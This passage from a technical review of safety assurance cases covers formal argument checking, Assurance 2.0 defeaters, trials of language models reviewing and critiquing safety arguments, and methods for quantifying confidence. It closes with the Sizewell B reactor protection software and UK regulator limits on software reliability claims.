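Formal arguments also take more work. Three of the 20 papers propose writing an ordinary argument first and then translating it into a formal one. In another project, some industrial partners saw no use for the formal part and wanted to go straight to the informal arguments behind it.

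Translating an argument into formal logic can also move an error into a premise. For example, an engineer might write a rule that any program that passes code review and its unit tests will meet its deadlines. The rule is false, but a proof checker will accept it and apply it correctly. Graydon concludes that people still have to review the whole argument, including the formal parts, because a premise may be harmless in one place and misleading in another.

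### Rushby's case for checking by machine

Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, distinguishes logic doubt, which is about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, from epistemic doubt, which is about whether the premises are accurate and complete. He argues that a machine can remove the logic doubt, which lets people concentrate on the premises.

He also cites the disagreement between Greenwell's reviewers as evidence that human review is not very reliable. That is a fair reading of the audit, but the disagreement doesn't show that a proof checker would help, because it was about faults that a proof checker can't detect.

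Rushby's worked example gives better support. He translated a short written argument about a control system with three hazards into the language of PVS, a program for checking proofs. Starting the translation was enough to show him, before PVS had proved anything, that the paragraph on how the team had developed the software did not connect with the rest of the argument.

In the next part of the example, imaginary reviewers ask what happens if the second and third hazards occur together. Rushby gives a premise a switch, which he calls a defeater, so that a reviewer can turn off any premise she doubts and see whether the proof still works:

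1. The developers add a rule that dealing with each hazard separately also deals with both together. The proof succeeds.
2. The reviewers doubt the rule and turn it off. The proof fails.
3. The developers add that a similar system has already coped with a similar hazard. The proof succeeds again.
4. The reviewers doubt that the two systems are similar enough and turn that premise off too. The proof fails.
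5. The developers reply that the two justifications are independent and together are surely enough. The reviewers accept this and tell PVS that either justification may be wrong, but never both. The proof succeeds.

PVS shows that the conclusion now depends on the last statement. That statement is stronger than independence, since two independent justifications can both be wrong by chance, and Bloomfield and Littlewood found even independence hard to believe. Reviewers cannot tell from the proof how doubtful the statement is.

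According to Graydon, Rushby was the only author in the survey to say plainly that the benefit of formal checking was a hypothesis that needed testing. In 2010, Rushby had written that the value of such checking depends on whether bad logic is a significant danger in real safety cases. He suspected that it might be, because checking programs had found subtle flaws in his own proofs.

### Deductive steps in plain language

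Rushby's later work with Robin Bloomfield avoids some of these drawbacks. Their method, Assurance 2.0, keeps the argument in ordinary language but requires every step to be deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) that if the subclaims only strongly suggest the claim above them, then either the step is fallacious or a subclaim is missing. The gap between the subclaims and the claim could hide a safety flaw.

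An author closes the gap by adding a side-claim that states the conditions under which the step is deductive. If the argument covers hazards one by one, the conditions are that the list is complete and that the argument also covers the hazards in combination. Graydon's objection still applies, because writing this down doesn't make anyone more certain that the list is complete. But reviewers can now challenge a specific statement instead of having to notice that something is missing.

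An author can use only five kinds of step:

- making a vague claim precise
- replacing a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as a design with the finished program
- splitting a claim into parts
- calculating a result
- bringing in evidence

These restrictions make the logic easy to check. The argument must form one connected diagram with a single main claim at the top, and every branch must end in evidence or a stated assumption. The software for drawing the diagram enforces these rules, so the argument is valid as soon as it is complete. Readers don't need symbolic logic. When something needs a long mathematical proof, such as the correctness of a program, engineers do the proof separately and cite the result as evidence.

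Assurance 2.0 also separates what a piece of evidence measures from what it is supposed to show. In Eurocontrol's argument about training, "we have specified the training" would be one claim and "the training is valid" another. The author would have to justify the step from the first to the second, and would probably find that difficult.

This could help reviewers catch several kinds of fault that the audit found. Wrong reasons, wrong conclusions, hasty generalisations and composition involve a step that doesn't hold, and together they account for 25 of the 45 faults, or 11 of 31 if the repeated inference counts once. Requiring each step to be complete might also expose some of the missing evidence. But a reviewer can still accept a false justification. Both of Greenwell's reviewers found the two composition faults without this method, so the improvement could be smaller than these counts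 suggest.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

Assurance 2.0 also relies on defeaters, which in this method are written objections that anyone can attach to any part of the diagram. In the scheme Bloomfield and colleagues describe, each claim is true, false or unsupported. An unanswered objection makes the claim it concerns unsupported, and that status passes up the diagram to the main claim, so nobody can call the case finished while the objection stands.

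The inspector in the earlier example objects that the simulator never produced a slow pressure leak. If she is mistaken, the engineers can show it, for example with a log of slow leaks that the simulator produced. If she is right, they have to change the argument or the system, or openly accept the problem as a small remaining risk. They can keep the objection and its answer on file for later readers with the same worry.

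If a subclaim turns out to be false, the rules of formal logic mark the claim above it as unsupported. Marking it as false would be an easy mistake to make, but a claim can be true even when the argument for it fails.

A more worrying design choice is that the software treats every step as sound until someone objects, so a case that nobody has read carefully can look the same as one that has passed a long review. A company could reduce this risk by recording who examined each step and what they looked for.

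Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers can stop when they are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. To reach that point, they must judge what is missing, which the mechanics in the fault tree experiment did badly. A systematic search would therefore be useful, but the report by Bloomfield and colleagues leaves that subject to a separate document. Rushby had earlier passed on a suggestion that engineers treat the safety case as a product that can fail and look for its weaknesses with the methods they use on machines, such as fault trees. The company in Diemert's interviews that found about 25 problems had searched for doubts systematically, but no one compared its search with an ordinary second review of the same length.

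### Reviews by people and language models

Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) point out in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* that manual reviews require expensive expertise. Researchers have since started using language models to suggest objections and review whole arguments.

In 2024 Viger and colleagues used a language model to produce 171 objections to two industrial assurance cases. One case, with a diagram of 317 nodes, was for a car's adaptive cruise control. The other, with 506 nodes, was for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. One objection was that the collider's protection relied completely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses.

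Two safety experts rated three parts of each objection: what was wrong, where, and why. A part scored 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, measured the experts' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for as much agreement as chance would produce:

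| Part of the objection | Cruise control | Collider |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it is wrong | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it is wrong | −0.02 | 0.15 |

In the cruise control case, the experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 explanations of why an objection mattered, when about 43 matches would be expected by chance. Both experts scored nearly all of the explanations 1 or 2, so they mostly disagreed about whether an explanation was generic or specific. Two experts can therefore apply the same simple scale very differently, though these scores don't show that either expert accepted objections the other thought worthless.

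Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to give the scores automatically. It reproduced human ratings with an average F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number with a maximum of 1. The researchers trained the program on objections that both experts had scored the same, which may have been the easier ones. A consistent score also doesn't show that an objection identifies a real flaw.

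Yu and colleagues had four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each review the arguments in four assurance cases. They used three sets of instructions and four criteria, and repeated every review five times, which gave 960 reviews. The models' ratings agreed about as well as expected by chance. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement, the scores ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and were below 0 in nine of the 12 comparisons.

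One human assessor then rated the reviews on a scale where 1 was the best score. Detailed instructions made the reviews much more informative, improving the range of average scores from 2.65–3.65 to 1.1–2.05. But even with detailed instructions, the models were more useful for checking notation, with an average score of about 2.4, than for criticising the argument, with about 3.2. The models also criticised some arguments for relying on outside documents that the researchers hadn't given the models.

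In the safety case for an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to patients, two claims had the same label, G3. One was about giving too much of a drug and the other about giving too little. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the first had no evidence below it. Gemini reported that both lacked evidence, although the second had plenty. GPT-4.1 found all five labels that occurred twice in the case, but the models as a group reliably found only about half of such duplicates.

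An ordinary program that knew the rules of the notation could find every duplicate label and every claim without evidence. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) points out that these rules vary because organisations draw their diagrams differently. Still, it makes little sense to use a language model for faults that a simple program can find reliably.

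Language models could be more useful for finding informal faults, which proof checkers miss. The developers of these four models have since released better ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The study also couldn't measure what share of the faults any model found, because nobody in it knew how many the four cases contained. Inserting known faults beforehand would make that possible.

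Companies may also use language models to write the arguments. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) quotes a US Federal Aviation Administration roadmap that says software could generate certification documents automatically. In the talk *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) raised the possibility that people produce good cases because they struggle with them. As a small example, Rushby found the disconnected paragraph by doing the translation himself. A company that automates the writing could end up with a tidier argument but engineers who understand their system less well.

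### Where the returns diminish

The first steps towards formality probably bring the most benefit for the effort. Once the argument is in a diagram, it takes little work to check that every claim has support and that no label occurs twice, and the infusion pump case shows that people do make such mistakes. Stating each step's assumptions in plain language takes more work but gives reviewers something definite to challenge.

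Translating the whole argument into symbolic logic probably adds much less. It excludes many readers, and its distinctive benefit is catching formal fallacies, of which the audit found none. It makes more sense for the parts of a case that are already mathematical, such as a proof about a program, where mistakes are easy to make and hard to see. This conclusion fits Strigini's view that each increase in formality helps less than the last, but it rests mostly on reasoning about a few examples. None of the studies by Greenwell, Viger, Yu or Rohlinger compares three degrees of formality on the same argument.

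Graydon proposed measuring five things:

- how many formal fallacies reviewers miss, and how much time automatic checking saves
- how long it takes to formalise an argument
- how quickly and how well people from different professions understand the result
- whether formal templates reduce mistakes in writing arguments
- whether assessors reach more consistent judgements about whether evidence is sufficient

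The ratings that Rohlinger and colleagues analysed come closest to the last of these, but they concern the quality of objections and don't compare formal with informal arguments. Greenwell and colleagues planned trials in which students and professional engineers would look for faulty arguments with and without their list of fallacies. The same design would work for testing formality if each group received a different version of one safety case, with the same formal and informal faults planted in every version. Graydon thought that results from even one or two systems would be better than none.

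## Calculating confidence in an argument: methods, counterexamples and use

A proof checker can show that an argument's steps are logically valid, but a regulator also wants to know how likely the main claim is to be true. Bishop and colleagues' bound on a system's expected pfd depends on this, because it weights the claimed failure rate by the probability that the safety case is right. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a confidence calculated from the argument could supply this probability.

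### Why people want one number

Companies could also use a number for confidence to decide how much assurance to pay for. Standards sort software by how much harm it could do, with five levels in DO-178C for aircraft and four in IEC 61508. Less dangerous software needs less evidence, but it's hard to say how much less without measuring what the evidence achieves. Engineers could use the numbers to compare two versions of an argument, or to find the part where more testing would help most.

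Verbal estimates of confidence can also be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the statistician David Spiegelhalter on the Bay of Pigs, the American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Decision makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Numerical estimates can mislead too. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, engineers were seriously worried about how its rubber seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

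### From judgements about parts to a number for the whole

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 review for NASA by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, covers 12 methods from 15 papers. Five use Bayesian belief networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory or something close to it, and one uses weighted averages. In a typical method, an assessor rates each piece of evidence, and a rule combines the ratings into a rating for the claim they support. This repeats at each level of the argument until the main claim has a rating.

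Dempster–Shafer theory separates ignorance from disbelief. In ordinary probability, an assessor who is 70% confident in a claim assigns the other 30% to its being false. In Dempster–Shafer theory, she can assign 70% to the claim being true, 10% to its being false and 20% to "I don't know".

Ayoub, Chang and colleagues used this idea in 2013 to rate an argument about a system with two hazards. A fault tree analysis and a set of tests both support the claim that the second hazard is sufficiently unlikely. The assessor rates how far each is sufficient, insufficient or uncertain:

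| Evidence | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Testing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The rule for combining them has three steps:

1. Add up the combinations where at least one is sufficient and the other doesn't contradict it: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66.
2. Add up the contradictions, where one is sufficient and the other insufficient: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19. Discard these, which leaves 0.81.
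3. Divide 0.66 by 0.81 to get 0.815.

Two moderate ratings have therefore produced a higher one, which is reasonable if the fault tree and the tests are independent. The first hazard is rated 0.8 on the basis of a formal proof. The method averages the two hazards' ratings, which gives about 0.807 for the whole argument.

Belief networks can work in a similar way. In 2011 Denney, Pai and Habli turned part of an argument about a pitot probe, which measures an aircraft's airspeed, into a ten-node network. Experts rate six of the nodes, including whether a proof is correct, on a scale from "very low" to "very high". The other four are weighted averages of the nodes below them. The network gave the main claim a 64% chance of deserving high confidence and a 23% chance of deserving very high confidence. The paper didn't include all the settings, so Graydon and Holloway had to find the missing ones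 by trial and error to reproduce the result.

This network has the same shape as the argument, with arrows only from each claim to the one it supports. Bloomfield and Rushby object that it therefore has the complexity of a belief network without its main advantage, the ability to represent how subclaims depend on each other. A computer can't add those connections automatically, because the argument doesn't contain them.

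### Strigini's three warnings

Cyra and Górski, who proposed one of the Dempster–Shafer methods, justified it by saying that people reason badly about complex, uncertain evidence. They cited Strigini's 2004 paper, which supports that point but also describes what can go wrong with the formal alternative.

Strigini had worked with belief networks since the 1990s, including networks for assessing computer systems in nuclear plants. He found small ones useful but warned of three problems that better mathematics would not solve.

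The first is that people misunderstand the notation. A diagram of circles and arrows seems easy to read, so experts may approve it without realising what it implies. One example comes from the manual of SERENE, a European research project, which recommended calculating safety from two nodes, one for how often failures occur and one for how severe they are. This looks sensible, but Graydon and Holloway constructed two systems that it can't tell apart:

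| How often the failure occurs | Severity in the good system | Severity in the bad system |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁹ | 10 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁵ | 10³ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10³ | 10⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 10 | 10⁹ |

Multiplying each frequency by its severity and adding the results shows that the bad system is about a million times riskier, because its most common failure is also its worst. But both systems have the same four frequencies and four severities, and the network doesn't record which frequency belongs with which severity.

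Strigini's colleagues were working on ways to show experts what their networks implied, so that they could notice when this conflicted with their beliefs.

His second warning was that people build larger models than they can check, or sometimes even understand. The number of judgements grows quickly. A yes-or-no node that depends on three other yes-or-no nodes needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. A 2012 method by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues requires 12 nodes, nine probabilities and a table for every step of the argument. An argument with 100 steps would need 1,200 nodes, 900 probabilities and 100 tables.

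Even small networks are hard to check. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report includes one with five nodes, for a program's specification, how easy the specification is to test, the test oracle, the program itself and the test result. They say the software they used gave an incorrect program a 33% chance of passing its tests, but the probabilities they list give only about 14%. Their table gives an incorrect program a 30% chance of passing when the oracle is faulty. Changing that to 86% produces exactly the published figure, so someone probably entered the number wrongly.

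The mistake did no harm, because they had made up the probabilities to illustrate the method. Their advice to check that the specification is testable still holds, because the check lowers the chance of accepting an incorrect program whichever figure is used. In a real safety case, though, a regulator who saw only the result would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

Strigini's third warning was that results affect decisions even when people know the results are untrustworthy. This is plausible given what psychologists know about anchoring. If a manager sees "97% confident" and then hears that the model is unreliable, he may still be more confident than if he had never seen the number. Better software might help with the first two problems, but Strigini doubted that people would always heed its warnings.

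He gave no figures for any of the three warnings, but the third would be easy to test. Researchers could give two groups of assessors the same safety case, show only one group a number labelled as unreliable, and compare the groups' decisions.

### The evidence for the methods

Graydon and Holloway looked for evidence that each of the 12 methods gives results good enough for deciding whether a system should go into service. They found tests for only two. The other proposals relied on worked examples or on the respectability of the underlying mathematics. For example, one paper argued that belief networks are suitable because they have a sound basis in Bayes' theorem. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that an assessor has drawn the right network or supplied the right probabilities.

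Cyra and Górski tested their method on 31 master's students, divided into three groups. Each student judged five simple arguments by rating the main claim after being told how good the premises were. When students rated the same argument twice, their two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 steps on the scale. The method's ratings differed from the students' by 0.7 to 1.1 steps.

The method therefore predicts a student's answer almost as well as the student can repeat it. This is a respectable result, but Cyra and Górski had used the same answers to set up the method, so it looks more accurate than it would on new arguments. Agreement with students also doesn't show that the ratings are right. If people tend to overestimate the chance that several statements are all true, a method fitted to their answers will do the same.

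The other test was a survey in which Nair and colleagues presented their method to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would lead to more accurate assessments. Thirteen agreed, four of them strongly, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. The experts had no data on the method's accuracy, and study participants often give the answer they think the researchers want.

### Two counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway then tried to make each method produce an absurd result. To avoid being accused of misusing a method, they started from its inventors' example and kept the weights and rules as similar as possible. They succeeded with nine of the 12 methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example and one had an unsuitable example.

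One counterexample extends the two-hazard argument by Ayoub and colleagues to 21 hazards. Engineers have proved that the first 20 can't occur, and each proof has a rating of 0.8. The last hazard has a rating of 0.815, based on the fault tree and the tests, so the average rating is 0.801.

Suppose an engineer then discovers that someone typed the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20. The proof is worthless, and its rating falls to 0.05. The new average is

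(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

The method still accepts the argument even though there is practically no evidence that the engineers have dealt with one of the hazards. It also accepts the argument if the proofs are fine but hazard 21 has occurred in operation far more often than the limit allows. The rating then falls only to 0.777.

This will happen with any method that takes a simple average over many hazards, because the more hazards there are, the less each one can change the result.

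Multiplying the ratings avoids that problem but creates another. Graydon and Holloway tested Cyra and Górski's method, which multiplies in such cases, on a system with 20 hazards. The assessor was certain that the engineers had dealt with four of them, had very high confidence about 13 and had high confidence about three. The method produced a rating of very low confidence in the system's safety. It produced the same rating for a system where the assessor was certain about 19 hazards and had almost no evidence about the other. Any threshold that rejected the second system would also reject the first, which may be as good as most real systems get.

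The other counterexample uses the method by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues. Engineers have eliminated hazards A and B, and conclude that the system is safe. This depends heavily on whether A and B are the only hazards:

| Confidence that the list of hazards is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (the original example) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

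An assessor who is almost sure that the engineers have missed a hazard should not be 86% confident that the system is safe. The method uses the same network for every step of every argument, and in this case the completeness of the list of hazards hardly affects the network's result.

Some absurd results come from a method's questions rather than its arithmetic. One question in Nair and colleagues' method is whether there is information on the competence of the people who identified the hazards. If the records show that two engineers did this work and that both are incompetent, the truthful answer is still yes. The method can then rate their work as highly trustworthy if they worked independently and attended the right workshops.

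A defender could reply that every method fails in some unusual cases and may still do better than unaided judgement. Graydon and Holloway accept that this is possible, but say that showing it would take experiments or historical studies. They also point out that few of the papers explain how to use the result, for example how a regulator would decide whether 80% is enough.

Their case against the methods is strongest where ordinary conditions easily trigger a failure, such as a system having 21 hazards or a list of hazards being incomplete. But they didn't test how well people perform without the methods, so the review can't show that a regulator who ignores the calculations will make better decisions.

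### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby published a method that they say avoids these counterexamples. The method is part of Assurance 2.0. The numerical calculation comes last in the review of a case, and only after reviewers have resolved all the defeaters and agreed that the argument is logically sound.

To calculate it, an assessor imagines all the ways in which a claim could be false, with a probability for each. Confidence in the claim is the share of the total probability left for its being true once the evidence has ruled some of these out. The rule for combining subclaims depends on how they divide up the work. With confidences of 90%, 85% and 80% in three subclaims, the results are:

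| How the subclaims relate | Rule | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence for the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |
| Evidence for the same claim that overlaps completely | Take the highest | 90% |
| Separate cases, weighted 50%, 20% and 30% | Weighted average | 86% |
| Steps that each depend on the one before | Multiply, using 89% and 95% for the later steps | 76.1% |
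| All needed, relationship unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |

The weighted average suits an argument that deals with hazards one by one. In one example, 60% of the risk comes from the first hazard alone, 30% from the second alone and 10% from everything else, including both together. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%. The assessor then multiplies this by her confidence in the side-claim that the three cases are separate and complete. If that is 99%, the final figure is 89.6%.

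Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the fourth rule with a safety case for an AI system. They recommend belief networks for more complicated relationships, but only if someone designs the network for that particular argument.

### Whether the reply works

The new method deals well with the incomplete list of hazards. Completeness is a side-claim, so the method multiplies confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence that the list is complete. If an assessor has 90% confidence in the rest of the argument, her overall confidence is 89.9% if she is 99.9% sure the list is complete, 76.5% if she is 85% sure, and 0.09% if she is 0.1% sure.

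The example with 21 hazards is harder to answer. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their averaging rule, like most others, isn't very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They reply that the situation would never arise, because reviewers would not have accepted the claim about hazard 20 as true, and the review would stop until the engineers had fixed the problem.

That protects against a proof that everyone knows is worthless, but it gives less protection if the reviewers are unsure and let the claim through. If confidence is 60% for one hazard and 95% for the other 20, and all have equal weight, the average is 93.3%. A regulator who reads only the average will probably not notice anything wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the calculation can reveal such weak subclaims, but someone has to look at the separate figures to see them. They also suggest multiplying the confidences or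 adding the doubts as an extra check, since a weak subclaim strongly affects both results.

Graydon and Holloway also objected that the result can depend on how engineers divide up the hazards. For example, two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50% have an average confidence of 72.5%. If the engineers split the first into ten smaller subclaims, each with 95% confidence, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because arguments usually divide naturally and smaller pieces of evidence would each deserve less confidence. A simpler answer is to give the ten pieces the same total weight as the original subclaim, which keeps the average at 72.5%.

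A more basic limitation of the averaging rule is that it works only if exactly one of the cases will apply. In the two-hazard example, 90.5% is the chance that the argument holds for whichever case comes next. But a safety case may claim that the engineers have dealt with every hazard. If the three subclaims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or 68.4%. A company that reports 90.5% without explaining what the figure measures could easily mislead a regulator.

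The new method can also produce an implausible result. In the earlier example about unreachable code, testing alone gives 95% confidence, and adding independent static analysis raises it to 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 99.5% by the assessor's confidence that the two kinds of evidence are independent and diverse enough. If that confidence is 90%, the result is about 89.5%, which they take to mean that the second kind adds little.

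The result is lower than the 95% from testing alone, although nothing has made the tests less trustworthy. This differs from Littlewood and Wright's reversal, in which good results gave the assessor a reason to doubt the oracle. Here the loss comes from the formula, which gives the argument no credit if the side-claim is false, even though the engineers would still have their tests. An alert assessor could avoid the problem by using the rule for overlapping evidence, which would give 95%.

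### The judgement that remains

An assessor who uses the 2025 method still has to decide:

- how likely each claim is to be true, given the evidence for it
- which of the rules fits each step
- how much of the risk belongs to each separate case
- how likely each assumption and side-claim is to be true
- whether to apply an extra correction, which the method allows if she thinks it desirable
- whether the remaining doubts are small enough to ignore

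The second decision can matter more than the rest. In the table of rules, the same confidence in the subclaims leads to a doubt of anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, depending on the rule. Two assessors who agree about all the evidence could still differ by a factor of 150. The teams that studied the ammonia plant had a similar problem, because they did their arithmetic correctly but chose different inputs.

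Bloomfield and Rushby describe the results as subjective judgements and recommend the method only as an addition to checking the logic and looking for defeaters. They think trying different values may be more useful than any single result. For example, an engineer could see whether the main claim depends more on the oracle or on the specification, and spend the testing budget accordingly. This can work even with rough numbers, provided that the ranking stays the same when the numbers vary.

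Their report supports the method with derivations and examples, not with trials on assessors. Graydon and Holloway had proposed three tests that would suit it:

- Several people should get similar results when they apply the method to the same argument.
- Different but equally acceptable arguments about the same system should get similar results.
- Over a large number of past cases, systems with higher calculated confidence should have had fewer accidents.

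The last test needs records that companies rarely release, but a university could run the first in an afternoon. It would also show whether assessors choose the same rule for each step. Passing it would not be enough to validate a method, because a method that always gave a result of "medium" would be consistent.

### What practitioners use

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, who had worked on assurance for an average of 16 years. All of them used review, 12 used defeaters and nine used checklists. They generally preferred methods that don't produce a number, and doubted that numerical methods were trustworthy. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, some were sceptical that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number".

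Participants also complained about extra work, poor guidance and results that were subjective or hard to interpret. These complaints would apply to most of the 12 methods. One method needs a separate diagram of at least 51 boxes for each piece of evidence in the main argument.

The practitioners also had doubts about their preferred methods. One said that "we put a lot of store in peer review", probably more than he or she was comfortable with. Only five described reviews in which someone checks whether the premises support the conclusion at each step of the argument. People who used defeaters said it was hard to know when to stop looking for them. They also disagreed about whether to leave resolved defeaters in the finished case, where readers who don't know the method might mistake them for faults.

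Counting defeaters is one way to get a simple number without probabilities. Diemert and colleagues describe a proposal to report how many of the known doubts the engineers have resolved, such as 10 out of 12. But practitioners pointed out that engineers can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater. A company could therefore improve its score by adding easy doubts and then resolving them.

The interviews are weak evidence about the profession as a whole. The researchers recruited people they already knew, 13 of the 19 were in North America, and nearly half had worked on assurance cases for cars. Even if the sample had been random, the 13 participants with a negative opinion of numerical methods would be consistent with anywhere from about 45% to 85% of all practitioners sharing that opinion. People who know each other may also have learned the same methods, which could make defeaters look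 more popular than they are.

Classifying the answers took judgement too. Two analysts independently labelled each passage, agreeing on 57% of the detailed labels at first and 97% after discussion. This judgement matters little for simple facts, such as whether somebody uses checklists, but more for opinions.

Few participants had used a numerical method on a real system, so the interviews can't show whether one would have helped. Graydon and Holloway reached a similar conclusion using a different method. A fair comparison would also have to test peer review, because the two reviewers in the audit by Greenwell and colleagues mostly found different faults in the same safety cases.

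## Industrial cases: Sizewell B and the Nimrod aircraft

A fair test of peer review or of a numerical method would need complete safety cases with known outcomes, and these are scarce. Gao, Karpati and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System*, found few public examples of accepted cases with enough detail to show good practice. Two British safety cases are better documented in public than most because Parliament took an interest in them. One supported the protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, and the other was for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969.

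### Two protection systems for one reactor

Sizewell B is Britain's only pressurised water reactor, and its design began in the 1980s. Its protection systems do the same job as the shutdown computer in the earlier examples, and also start other safety equipment.

In June 1989 the energy minister Michael Spicer told MPs that the designers had divided this work between two systems. A computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, and a secondary system without computers would protect against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). Two years later a minister added that the secondary system used established British technology (Hansard, 1991).

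*Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) describes four channels in each system, any two of which can vote to trigger a shutdown. One faulty channel therefore can't shut the reactor down, and the system can still do so with two channels dead. Voting gives much less protection against a design error, because all four channels may contain it. A second system built in a different technology defends against that kind of error.

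A second system also reduces what anyone has to claim for the software. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault may go unprotected no more than once in 10 million years:

| Fault | Protection | pfd needed from the software |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | Software only | 10⁻⁶ |
| Once in 10 years | Software and a secondary system with a pfd of 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Once in 10,000 years | Software only | 10⁻³ |

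For common faults, the secondary system makes the reliability requirement on the software a thousand times less strict. The software can handle rare faults alone, because they occur so seldom that the requirement is relaxed in the same way. The designers could therefore leave rare faults out of the secondary system and keep it simple.

The middle row assumes that the two systems fail independently. If a shared misunderstanding of the plant caused both to fail on one demand in 10,000, their combined pfd would be about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times worse than the target. Using different technology in each system makes a shared fault less likely but doesn't rule out a shared mistake about what the reactor needs.

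### The evidence for the software

The software still needed its own safety case. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe the issue as what probability of failure on demand (pfd) anyone could claim for it. The argument had two legs, following a "special case" procedure in the nuclear inspectors' principles. One leg used indirect evidence, such as the quality of the design process, and the other used direct examination of the finished system, including static analysis and testing.

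The government's nuclear inspectorate decided whether this was enough. A minister told MPs, as recorded in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, that the inspectorate wanted a robust demonstration of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing. It would not consent to the software's use until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable case. It also would not let anyone load fuel until it had assessed both protection systems.

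Ward (1993) reported on code analysis done after the developers had written the program, in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*. This was only some of the code analysis. Static analysis checks the source code, but the computer runs a translation of that code stored in its memory chips, and the translation may contain errors. Two Nuclear Electric engineers had addressed this problem in a 1992 paper on showing that the source code and the contents of the chips are equivalent.

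Each piece of evidence therefore addressed a fairly narrow question. Bloomfield and Littlewood note that experts still assessed both legs by judgement. They had to judge whether a process was sound and whether an analysis was thorough. Experts can get some feedback on such questions, and the secondary system limited the damage if they were wrong.

The work at Sizewell also contributed to the idea of a structured safety case, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. They recall that Bloomfield was working for the state electricity company on how to assess this kind of software.

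### A ceiling on software claims

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates British nuclear sites, still uses much the same approach. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) tells inspectors to look for "production excellence" and for "independent confidence building", in which people outside the supplier examine the finished product. If one leg is stronger, ONR may expect less from the other, but both have to be sound.

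The guidance limits the claim at both ends. Without a robust justification, an operator should claim a pfd of no better than about 0.3 for a computer-based system, which treats it as failing on three demands in ten. With the best justification that current techniques allow, the limit for a single system is 10⁻⁴. In between, the limit depends on how important the system is to safety:

| Class of system | Claim ONR initially accepts | Strongest claim after further assessment |
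|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

British inspectors' draft guidance already set a limit of 10⁻⁴ when Littlewood and Strigini wrote about it in 1993, so the figure has not changed in thirty years. ONR does not rule out that better software engineering could justify a lower limit.

ONR cites international guidance and earlier expert reports to support the limit, but does not derive it. The limit roughly matches what testing can show. If each simulated demand took ten minutes, the roughly 46,000 failure-free tests needed to support a claim of 10⁻⁴ would occupy one test rig for about 320 days, and testing for 10⁻⁵ would take almost nine years.

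These figures are for claims made with 95% to 99% confidence. For a plant's overall risk analysis, operators normally use best estimates, with 50% confidence, and ONR may accept a best estimate below 10⁻⁴ in that analysis. At 50% confidence, the same 46,000 failure-free tests support a much lower pfd, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

ONR also tries to stop operators from getting round the limits. Three minor control systems with a pfd of 0.3 each would have a combined pfd of 0.027 if they failed independently. Since the same software fault might affect several of them, ONR would allow about 0.1 for all of them together. Where an operator needs diverse systems for the most important safety functions, at least one of those systems should not use a computer.

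If independent checks reveal many faults, ONR doubts the production process as well. It expects the operator to correct the faults, re-examine the process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks. This rule reflects the connection between the two legs, which the models of separate argument legs also suggest.

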